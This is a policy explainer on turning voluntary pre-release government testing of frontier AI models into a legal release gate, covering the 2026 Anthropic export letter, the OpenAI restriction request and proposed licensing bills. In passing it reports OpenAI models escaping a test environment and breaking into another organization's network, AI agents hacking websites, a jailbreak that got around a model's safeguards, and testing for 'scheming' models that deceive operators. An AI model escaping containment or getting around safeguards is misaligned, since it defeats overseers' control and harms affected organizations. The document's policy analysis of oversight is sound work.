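# Making pre-release government testing of AI models legally binding

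## What government testing does now and what would make it binding

In pre-release government testing, a public body examines a new AI model before the developer offers it to customers. The testing mainly concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability. A small number of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The two main testers are the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the US Commerce Department, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) in the United Kingdom. Both work by agreement with the companies, and neither has the legal power to demand a model or stop a launch.

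Several bills and drafts in the US Congress would change that by creating a release gate, a legal rule that forbids a developer from releasing a model until a required review has ended in a specified way. Release here means external deployment, which is offering the model to outsiders. A gate written only for external deployment would not cover internal deployment, in which companies use new models themselves, for instance to write code.

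### What a test consists of

Testing begins when the developer gives government staff access to the model. In the United States, developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which NIST, CAISI's parent agency, published in May 2026 to set out the current arrangements. They do this because a commercial model refuses many dangerous requests, and a tester who sees only refusals learns little about what the model could do for someone who got around the safeguards.

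Testers check whether a model can help with cyberattacks, biological threats or chemical weapons. Specialists from other parts of government take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and some of the work can take place in classified settings. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, a news analysis of the May announcement, noted that the taskforce had not disclosed its benchmarks. The nearest public guide to how models are scored was an earlier CAISI comparison of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro with its rivals, which combined nine public benchmarks with one internal test of moving software tools between programming languages. That comparison measured general ability, so an outsider can learn little from it about how CAISI would judge a biological risk.

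The AI Security Institute (AISI) has evaluated AI models since November 2023 in domains that its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes as critical to national security and public safety. It tests models before and after release for dangerous abilities and weaknesses in their safeguards. According to its website, AISI and its American counterpart ran joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024.

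The results go to the developer and to officials. Some also reach the public through the AI Security Institute's trends report, which draws on two years of its model tests. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes findings that help companies strengthen their safeguards and make "risk-aware deployment decisions", which leaves the decisions with the companies. NIST calls the American equivalent "voluntary product improvements". A developer with a bad result may fix the model, postpone it, restrict it to a few customers or release it anyway.

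The testing is still useful. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that remained unreleased, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release. Companies may also share more material, and share it sooner, with a partner than with a regulator that could use it against them.

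### The legal footing of the two institutes

CAISI began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden. It signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024 and later renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on May 5, 2026, but the administration did not disclose their details. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had finalized a wider voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August without publishing it. Outsiders therefore cannot check how much notice a company has promised or what it may refuse.

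In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill to give the center a basis in statute, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Members still had questions about money and hiring. The bill would authorize $20 million a year, compared with an appropriation of up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the figure insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment. A committee vote does not make the bill law, and a basis in statute would not by itself give the center power to block a model. That power was still only a proposal in early December, when Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious bills that would create a new Commerce Department regulator and let the government block dangerous models.

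In the meantime, the executive branch can reorganize the center as it likes. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that by November 2026 CAISI had been officially renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The same Associated Press story, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), adds that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

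Britain's AI Security Institute, which describes itself as a directorate of a government department, also cannot compel companies to share models, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri state that only legislation could change this. Labour, the governing party, promised "binding regulation" for the few companies building the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto. About two years later, Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* was still urging the government to deliver it. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the government would "legislate wherever necessary". In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), he told companies, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", but he had no law to enforce this. A month later *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation,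 Science and Trade Committee, confirmed that the country had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. It listed ten gaps, including statutory access to models, safety evidence before release and a power to halt deployment.

The British arrangement gives AISI no legal right to models, and an episode in September 2026 showed how easily its access can be interrupted. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model. This was the second time in a month that the company had declined to submit a model, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The administration dropped the request in October, according to The Straits Times (2026) in *US reverses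 course on Britain's testing of AI models*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days.

### One model from notice to launch

Suppose a company has finished training a model called Heron and plans to sell access to it in six weeks.

The company first decides whether to tell CAISI and AISI about Heron. Without a testing agreement, it doesn't have to notify them, and they may learn of Heron from the launch announcement. A company with an agreement will probably notify them, since it wants to keep the government's goodwill, but its engineers may already have been using Heron internally for weeks.

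If the company does give notice, it still chooses whether to hand over the finished model or an earlier version, whether to include safeguards, and whether to share its own test results. If it supplies only the version with safeguards, the testers can measure how well Heron refuses requests but will struggle to find out what it can do. The testers might ask for a month and be offered only ten days, because the company sets the launch date.

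On the ninth day, the testers report that Heron, with its safeguards off, gives a novice usable help with a dangerous pathogen. The company's scientists read the same transcripts and conclude that the help adds little to what a good textbook offers. No rule sets how much help is too much, and no official has the authority to settle the disagreement. The Commons committee warned about this kind of situation when it said that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action where public and company assessments differ. The company is free to strengthen the refusals and ask for a retest or to launch on schedule, and it chooses to launch.

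The company can still withdraw Heron later if customers reach it through the company's servers. But once the company publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can keep a copy, and the company can't recall them if testers later find a problem.

A real American developer in 2026 had to deal with the White House as well as CAISI. White House measures included a June executive order on voluntary preclearance and restrictions on foreign access, and by July it was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. But the testing arrangements themselves did not bind Heron's maker at any step. A coalition of advocacy groups told the Senate in a September letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) that voluntary commitments "reach only as far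 as tech companies will allow them to".

### The six parts of a release gate

A law that closed each of Heron's exits, and that companies and courts could live with, would need six things.

- A trigger, which is the fact that brings a model or company under the legal duty. It could be training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP), a measured capability, or revenue. With a trigger in force, Heron's maker could not simply stay silent.
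- A standard of evidence. This covers what the review must establish and who carries the burden of proof, the duty to prove a disputed point; the side that carries it loses if the evidence is inconclusive. A developer might try to meet the standard with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Most bills aim at catastrophic risk, usually defined by a number of deaths or injuries or a sum of damage.
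- A power to delay the release or attach conditions to it. Legislators can add a corrective order, which is a binding instruction to fix a stated fault, and an emergency order, which stops or restricts a model at once and gets its review afterwards.
- Confidentiality. The law has to say what the developer must show the testers, how they protect it, and who decides when the developer wants to hold something back.
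- A deadline, together with a default rule for what happens when the deadline passes and the regulator has not decided.
- An appeal. The usual form is judicial review, in which a court examines whether the regulator acted lawfully and on adequate evidence.

The parts depend on one another, as a proposal from OpenAI shows. In June 2026 the company published a blueprint for a federal law requiring CAISI to evaluate models before release. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, reviewed each provision and found that CAISI could not block deployment and that the developer could release the model if CAISI had not finished in time. Such a law would have required Heron's maker to submit the model for testing, then let it launch over the testers' objection. Khan also observes that the requirement binds only in proportion to CAISI's capacity. With too few staff, the agency would miss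 the deadline and the model would be released untested. Removing the deadline would not solve the problem, because a regulator could then keep a model off the market by never deciding, and the company would have no decision to appeal.

The standard of evidence matters as much to the regulator as to the company. OpenAI's blueprint used the term "severe risk" in its provisions on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability without defining it. A law with that wording could not settle the dispute over Heron and the textbook. A regulator that refused release could not show that it had applied the law correctly, and a judge would have no standard for reviewing the refusal. Definitions also take time. Khan points to a 2022 American law on reporting cyber incidents, which four years later still had no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident. She warns that if Congress preempts state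 laws (displaces them with federal law) before the federal methods exist, there will be no working system for a while.

Developers will fight every request for their model weights if weak confidentiality rules give them good reason to fear for the weights' security. But rules that are too generous can hide the evidence. The blueprint would have let companies redact their public reports to protect security and trade secrets, and Khan found those categories "broad enough to absorb almost anything". She proposes that companies file a full version in confidence with the regulator, and that someone have the authority to rule on disputed redactions.

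Unlike the other elements, the appeal isn't needed to stop a model's release. But without it, a company wrongly refused would have no remedy except lobbying, probably of the White House, given the request that CAISI staff report to an office there.

The list omits money and staff because a statute can only authorize them, but every part of it depends on them. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, recalled that Britain's early laws on child labor in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them. Parliament responded in 1833 by creating an inspectorate, which at first had four people for thousands of mills.

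### Four positions on who may say no

People who agree that testing should be a legal duty still disagree about who should have the power to stop a release. Some favor prior approval, which means a developer can't release a model until the regulator approves it. Others favor review and objection, which lets the developer release the model after a set period unless the regulator objects, and the regulator may attach conditions. A third group would let officials test and investigate but require a judge's approval to block a model. A fourth would give no one a veto before release and would rely on mandatory disclosure and audits, in some versions by independent verification organizations, private bodies that the government licenses to audit or test AI developers.

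## How the US government restricted model releases in 2026 without a testing law

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to take two models off the market and persuaded OpenAI to hold back a third. Congress had passed no law on testing AI models, and President Trump had just signed an executive order that made government review voluntary.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order on June 2 because of worries about hacking. In April Anthropic had previewed Claude Mythos, a model that could find complicated software vulnerabilities and work out how to exploit them. Officials then argued for weeks about how restrictive and how mandatory a testing program should be. An early draft would have had developers hand over models up to 90 days before release, according to a Politico report that SiliconANGLE (2026) cited.

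The final text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring a model's advanced cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for developers. In the classified process, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether a model meets the threshold, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners" who receive it early. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, although many accounts describe them as coming before public release. The threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model would not meet it just because it could help someone make a pathogen.

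The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models "shall be construed to authorize" a licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. Officials therefore cannot cite the order as the source of a licensing power, but it does not ban such requirements, and another clause preserves whatever authority agencies already have by law. The Commerce Department used some of that authority ten days later.

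### The letter to Anthropic

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the public and had heavy safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defense. US and British government testers had examined Fable's safeguards before the launch. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the US government had also approved the release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

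On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses such letters to tell a single company, in confidence, that it needs a license for a particular kind of export. The requirement applies immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. The department had used these letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) called the breadth of this one unprecedented.

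Anthropic now needed a license to give any foreigner anywhere access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg story that News Times published as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

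The letter followed a report from researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Accounts differ on how serious it was and what happened next. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws.

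*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which Anthropic published at the end of the month, reported the company's own tests. Less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the one working exploit in Amazon's report. If these results are right, the government recalled a model over an ability that was already widely available. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

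The legal basis was also doubtful. Lutnick relied on a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and on a regulation against diverting goods to military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Neither clearly covers a customer who queries a model without receiving its weights. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote access to software as something other than an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that legislators thought the department lacked the power.

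The government could reply that access might amount to a transfer of the technology, because a foreign laboratory can put a huge number of questions to a model and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because the same regulations exempt compiled software from this kind of control even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct its source code. Rozenshtein considers the authority at least plausible. Export rules cover information necessary to develop controlled items, and some of a model's answers might qualify, but that would more easily justify blocking those answers than blocking every foreign user. On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, asked a federal court to strike down the directive.

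By then more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had asked the administration to lift the restrictions. On June 26 Lutnick dropped the license requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations and for Anthropic's foreign staff. He noted that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols and releases, and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30, 18 days after the first letter, he withdrew the controls on both models.

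Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, prompt warning of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

### The request to OpenAI

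Two White House offices asked OpenAI, but did not order it, to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that officials made the request because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

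OpenAI agreed and released the model to around 20 organizations on June 26, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, but it objected to such a process as a "long-term default", as Fortune (2026) reported. CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 the company announced a public launch for July 9. A source described this to Axios as a government green light, but a White House official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted."

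That was legally correct, but OpenAI had agreed to the limits two weeks after a government letter restricted the best models of a competitor, Anthropic. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, connected the two events at a House hearing in July. He said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the executive order's voluntary path, S&P Global (2026) reported. He also said that other agencies had not reviewed the Anthropic letter and had not needed to.

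### The senators' letter and the secret framework

The unpublished voluntary framework was ready by its August 1 deadline. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified, though the framework itself was not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

On August 4, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand and four other Democrats, Chris Coons, Mark Kelly, Adam Schiff and Mark Warner, wrote to the administration. They supported restrictions on dangerous models in principle, and cited a July incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into another organization's network as a reason for the government to act. But they objected to the process, according to a press release from Gillibrand's office, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026).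 The senators said the Commerce Department had acted on an undisclosed concern and then negotiated a settlement out of public view. They argued that the department owed Congress a full account of how it used its export power because Congress had delegated that power to it.

The senators asked what standards determined whether a model was a national security risk and which laws the administration was relying on. They also asked whether its approach would drive customers to Chinese models, which might look more predictable if American ones could suddenly become unavailable.

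In September a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published. Stan (2026) pointed out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers had largely missed the preview given to the big companies. The advocacy group Protect Democracy requested the records, sued for them and received 132 pages. Marcus (2026) found in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that readers could learn very little from these pages.

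Officials also kept intervening informally, as with the September request to keep new models from British testers. The White House accord of September 29 added more voluntary commitments.

### Which parts of a gate existed

Measured against the six parts of a release gate, the government's three interventions looked like this:

| Part | Executive order | Letter to Anthropic | Request to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
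| Trigger | A classified cyber threshold | Two models, by name | "Mythos-like" capability, according to a source |
| Standard of evidence | Classified benchmarks | "Unacceptable risk" of diversion to foreign military intelligence | None made public |
| Power to delay or set conditions | None | A license requirement, with penalties | None in law |
| Confidentiality | Protections for models that companies share | No terms made public | No terms made public |
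| Deadline | Up to 30 days of access | None: "until further notice" | None made public |
| Appeal | No enforceable rights | No set route; a customer sued | No order to appeal |

Only the letter had legal force, and it had the fewest limits. The order's 30-day period needs no rule for what happens when it ends, because the developer can release the model whatever the testers find. Under the letter, delay favored the government because the restrictions stayed in place until Lutnick changed his mind.

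Four House members from both parties noticed most of these gaps while the models were still offline. In their June 18 letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026), they asked Lutnick 12 questions, including whether Anthropic had seen the evidence and had a chance to fix the problem, whether the department had held other companies' models to the same standard, and who would decide when access could resume. A testing statute would normally settle such questions in advance.

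### Whether Congress must choose between improvised and statutory power

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI sees the June episode as an example of what happens when Congress does nothing. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) argues that unless Congress acts, the executive branch and security agencies will keep restricting models in a "haphazard, legally suspect, case-by-case" way, and that a federal statute would be more effective and more legitimate. The prediction is well supported, since officials restricted models from two companies within a month and Kessler told Congress that they could do so again.

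But export law is a poor substitute for the power to block a release. It applies to foreigners, and Americans lost access to Fable only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreign users. A company that verified nationality could have kept selling to Americans, including domestic terrorists. The regulations also exempt widely disseminated software, which could include a model whose weights are already public. Without a statute, then, the government may have no power over some of the most serious risks, which is a better argument for legislation than the one about improvisation.

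One intermediate option, suggested by Mayer Brown, is for BIS to publish a general control with technical thresholds that every developer can read. That would make the existing power more predictable without a new testing law, though doubts about remote access would remain. Legislation also would not necessarily include a power to block releases. The draft Great American AI Act would require audits of frontier developers, but Bullock concedes that it is unclear what would happen if an auditor found a company's precautions inadequate.

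Others conclude from the events of June that the government already has enough power. It got a stronger safeguard from Anthropic in 18 days and delayed GPT-5.6 without issuing an order. Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". A statutory regulator with hearings and deadlines might well have moved more slowly. But the government acted against Fable only after the public had been using it for three days, and its leverage over other companies depends on a legal theory that a court could reject.

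Others fear, with some reason, that officials would misuse a larger power. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the administration had put it on a national security blacklist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export letter. The think tank CEPA observed that, within 24 hours of a complaint from another company, officials had disabled a model that the government had reviewed before launch. The R Street Institute asked whether Washington now had a kill switch for any lab whenever someone reported a vulnerability. This doesn't prove a political motive, and the limits on GPT-5.6 suggest that officials were worried about more than one company. But outsiders can't rule out favoritism without a published standard.

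This is a reason to limit official discretion, and the lack of a testing law did not limit it in June. A statute with a public threshold, written reasons and an appeal would have given Lutnick less freedom. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed something similar, a government power to block models that would be based on outside assessment and protected against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". To get that protection, Congress would also have to restrict the use of export letters against models that the new law covers. Otherwise an official who failed to stop a release under the new procedure could send another letter.

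## The case for requiring approval before every release

Supporters of prior approval want every frontier model to stay off the market until a regulator approves it. Officials would then have less need for emergency letters like the one Lutnick sent in June, because they would have examined the model before its release.

### Why supporters want a required yes

Arguments for requiring approval often start with a medicine that killed more than 100 people in 1937, a case retold in *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for approving frontier models. The S.E. Massengill Company had made a liquid form of a common drug for strep throat. It checked the flavor, appearance and fragrance, but not whether the product was poisonous. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a compound used as antifreeze. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent out nearly all of its inspectors and chemists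 to recover what was left. The agency had no general power over unsafe drugs at the time, and could seize this one only because the name "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol, which it didn't. The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it.

Once a company publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them the way inspectors can collect bottles of a dangerous product. A model that stays on the company's servers can also do lasting harm before anyone switches it off, for example by helping someone make a pathogen. Fines and lawsuits come too late for harms like that, and the damages could exceed what any company can pay.

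The case for requiring approval, rather than only allowing a regulator to review and object, depends on who has the information. A developer knows what went into the model, what its own tests found and what worries its engineers. A regulator that has to prove danger must get this information from a company that benefits from withholding it. If the regulator must approve the release first, missing evidence delays it, so the company has a reason to provide that evidence. *Certified Safe* recommends considering an approval step in any system of AI regulation, because such a step promotes transparency and compliance.

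In the imaginary case of Heron, the model that gave a novice usable help with a pathogen, the company offered the testers ten days because it controlled the launch date. Under an approval rule, a short test would only have delayed the company's own sales. The two sides might still have disagreed about whether the help added much to what a textbook provides, but the company would have had to win that argument before launching.

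Supporters also point to competition. A company that spends three extra months on safeguards may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, and *Certified Safe* lists this pressure to skimp on safety among the structural causes of AI risk. A rule that binds every company reduces the disadvantage of being careful. But an American rule can do this only for models offered in the United States, and it can't stop people from downloading the weights of Chinese models.

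More people favor binding rules than favor prior approval. The September letter from ARI and its allies asked for mandatory government standards and for independent evaluation before both internal and external deployment, but not for approval of each release. Industry support may also have weakened. *Certified Safe* counted OpenAI's Sam Altman among the public supporters of approval regulation based on his 2023 Senate testimony, but OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would have let a developer launch without approval.

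### The MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organizations would evaluate the models, and a new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee the system. Schiff's news release described the bill as oversight of the most advanced and most dangerous AI development. Hashim and colleagues call it "a full-on licensing regime".

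Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, one of MONITOR's two rivals, also relies on independent verification organizations but sets no binding federal safety standards. The other, the SAFE AI Act, is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy that would place government evaluators inside the companies. Both would let companies release a model unless the government intervenes, whereas MONITOR would require government approval before each release. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

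Hashim and colleagues nevertheless rate SAFE as the strongest of the three. It covers internal deployment as well as release, and it would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. Requiring approval only before release would not restrict a developer from using an unreleased model to build the next one.

A licensing law also has to specify what the regulator must find before approving a model, and Hashim and colleagues' comparison does not include MONITOR's standard. Heron would fail if the regulator had to find that a model gives no useful help with biological weapons, but it might be approved if the regulator had to find only that the model adds little to what people can already look up.

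Hashim and colleagues add that MONITOR would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. The Center for American Progress similarly treats the government's July go-ahead for GPT-5.6 as approval in practice. A statute would settle whether a company needs such permission. Schiff had already complained about the informal system in the August letter to the administration, published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026). He and four other senators warned that when restrictions can arrive without notice, developers "may delay deployment or divert resources". A known procedure would address the lack of notice but not the delay, and it would extend some delay to every covered model.

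Critics also expect licensing to protect the dominant companies, because an application would cost a startup about as much as it would cost Google, which already has the lawyers. Schiff (2026) shares the worry, and wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that regulation should not "lock in monopolies". Supporters can answer that only a few companies would have to apply. *Certified Safe* put the training cost of the most capable models at over $100 million each in 2024, and the paperwork would add little to that.

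That answer works for companies that train their own frontier models, but less well for a small company that modifies someone else's open model. If each modified version needs approval, small companies will face the full cost of a system designed for large ones. If modified versions are exempt, someone can strip the safeguards from an approved model and publish the result legally.

### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill requires testing but not approval

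An older Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), faces the same problem because it covers anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced it in September 2025.

The bill would cover systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Their developers would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing program and, on request, hand over code, training data, weights and details of how they built the model. No one could deploy a covered system without complying, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day. The department would run classified tests, using attacks at least as good as real jailbreaks, to look for risks such as weaponization, loss of control and "scheming", in which a system deceives its operators. It would then give the developer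 a formal report.

But S. 2938 does not require a model to pass the tests or get approval before release. A developer that joins the program and hands over what the department requests has complied, and it may release the model even if the test report is terrible. Heron would have gone on sale on schedule. Licensing comes up only in a plan that the energy secretary must send to Congress within 360 days, with recommendations on standards, certification and "licensing requirements". The same two senators had proposed a licensing regime in a 2023 framework, but their bill puts that decision off until the government has test results to base it on. The program ends after seven years unless Congress renews it.

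In practice the bill could still delay a release. It doesn't define participation, set a deadline for the tests or limit how many requests the department can make. An unfriendly secretary could keep asking for material and treat the company as out of compliance until it arrived, and the bill provides no appeal procedure. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) concluded that the bill gives the department no authority to regulate, but that the duty to provide information and the penalty together make it "a de facto regulatory scheme". It also pointed out that the bill contains no new funding. If the department lacked the staff to test a model, a court might have to decide whether a developer waiting to be tested was already participating.

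The bill's list of harms would cause trouble if Congress later turned it into an approval standard. An "adverse AI incident" includes significant erosion of labor markets, which no one can measure by testing a model before release. A loss-of-control scenario includes any system that behaves contrary to its instructions, which nearly every chatbot sometimes does. Definitions this broad are tolerable in a program that collects data, but a regulator that had to rule out every harm on the list could never approve a model.

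Legisletter's *S. 2938* shows no progress on the bill since it was referred to committee on the day the senators introduced it. In September 2026, after groups of AI agents had hacked public websites, Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote and wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act before a six-week recess, and President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

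### How drug approval works

Most proposals for licensing AI models borrow from American drug law, which controls a new medicine through a sequence of permissions.

A drug company first tests a new compound in laboratory and animal studies. Before giving it to people, the company files an application with the FDA, and it may start the first trial after 30 days unless the agency orders a hold. Phase 1 tests safety and dosage, usually in 20 to 100 people, most of them healthy volunteers. Phase 2 gives the drug to up to several hundred patients with the disease, and Phase 3 usually enrolls 300 to 3,000. The FDA can halt the trials at any point.

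Prior approval comes only at the last step, when the company submits its results. It can't sell the drug until the FDA finds, based on controlled studies, that the drug is safe and effective for a stated use. The approval comes with a label that sets out the uses, doses and warnings. The company must keep reporting side effects afterwards, and the FDA can order more studies or withdraw its approval.

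Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days. Congress began requiring the FDA's approval in 1962, after a sedative called thalidomide caused severe birth defects, mostly outside the United States. The FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market under the older system, although people often cite the drug as proof that approval works. A reviewer named Frances Kelsey repeatedly found the application inadequate, and each time the company had to resubmit it. *Certified Safe* reports that the drug still caused 17 abnormal births in the United States. Its maker had given pills to doctors for testing while the application was pending, and the 1962 law also tightened the rules for trials. Limited previews of AI models carry a similar risk, since a small release can also do harm.

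The 1962 law also started a long argument about delay. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that it had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, with little gain in their quality. Other researchers attributed much of the fall to other causes. But few dispute that reviewers have a reason to be slow. They will have to explain themselves to Congress if they approve a harmful drug, but they hear few complaints when they delay a good one, because the patients it would have saved rarely know about it.

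An AI regulator would be under the same pressure, and its delays might achieve less. Suppose approval takes six months, and a Chinese company publishes a model with the same dangerous ability after three. The American rule then provides at most three months of protection, though it may also lead to better safeguards on the American model. Delay can also harm security when the model is good at finding software flaws, because defenders have to wait for it too. The regulator could reduce that harm by giving vetted defenders early access, much as a drug trial does for some patients.

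### What carries over to frontier models

*Certified Safe* bases its detailed design on another American system, the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) certification of new aircraft types. The steps in that process are similar to those for approving drugs.

| Stage | New drug | Frontier model under *Certified Safe* |
|---|---|---|
| Before the risky work begins | FDA has 30 days to object to the first human trial | Regulator authorizes training above a compute threshold |
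| During development | Trials in larger and larger groups, which the FDA can halt | Monitored training, while regulator and developer agree on requirements and experiments |
| Before sale | FDA approves the application | Regulator checks the experimental results against each requirement |
| Terms of sale | Label with uses, doses and warnings | "Model deployment card" with legal conditions |
| After sale | Side-effect reports, further studies, possible withdrawal | Continuing safety and security measures |

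Frontier models suit an approval requirement because they have few developers, go through similar stages of development and cost so much to train that a company could pay for extensive experiments. *Certified Safe* sensibly starts the approval process at training, because someone could steal a model, or its developer could use it internally, before any regulator had approved it. A law requiring approval only for external release would not have applied to the OpenAI models that escaped a test environment in July.

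Another advantage of the aircraft system is that the FAA and the manufacturer agree on a list of requirements for each new type of aircraft, so the FAA can add conditions when a design is unusual. An AI regulator could do the same when a model gains a new kind of ability. *Certified Safe* credits this process for there being only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024. In January 2025 a collision between an airliner and an army helicopter killed 67 people, but that was not a failure of aircraft certification.

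Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The crashes were partly a regulatory failure. The FAA had left much of the aircraft's certification work to Boeing's own employees, and its officials had not fully understood the new flight-control software. An AI regulator could easily become similarly dependent on the companies it oversees, since they employ most of the people who understand frontier models. This can happen without bribery if officials rely on an applicant's experts, negotiate requirements with them in private and hope to work with them later.

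An approval system captured by the companies it regulates may be worse than none, because customers will treat approval as a guarantee. Officials can also abuse the power by withholding approval from a company that has annoyed the White House. The company can appeal such a refusal, but a mistaken approval is harder to correct because the company won't want to challenge it and outsiders may not see the evidence. Supporters of required approval should therefore insist that the regulator publish its reasons for approvals as well as refusals.

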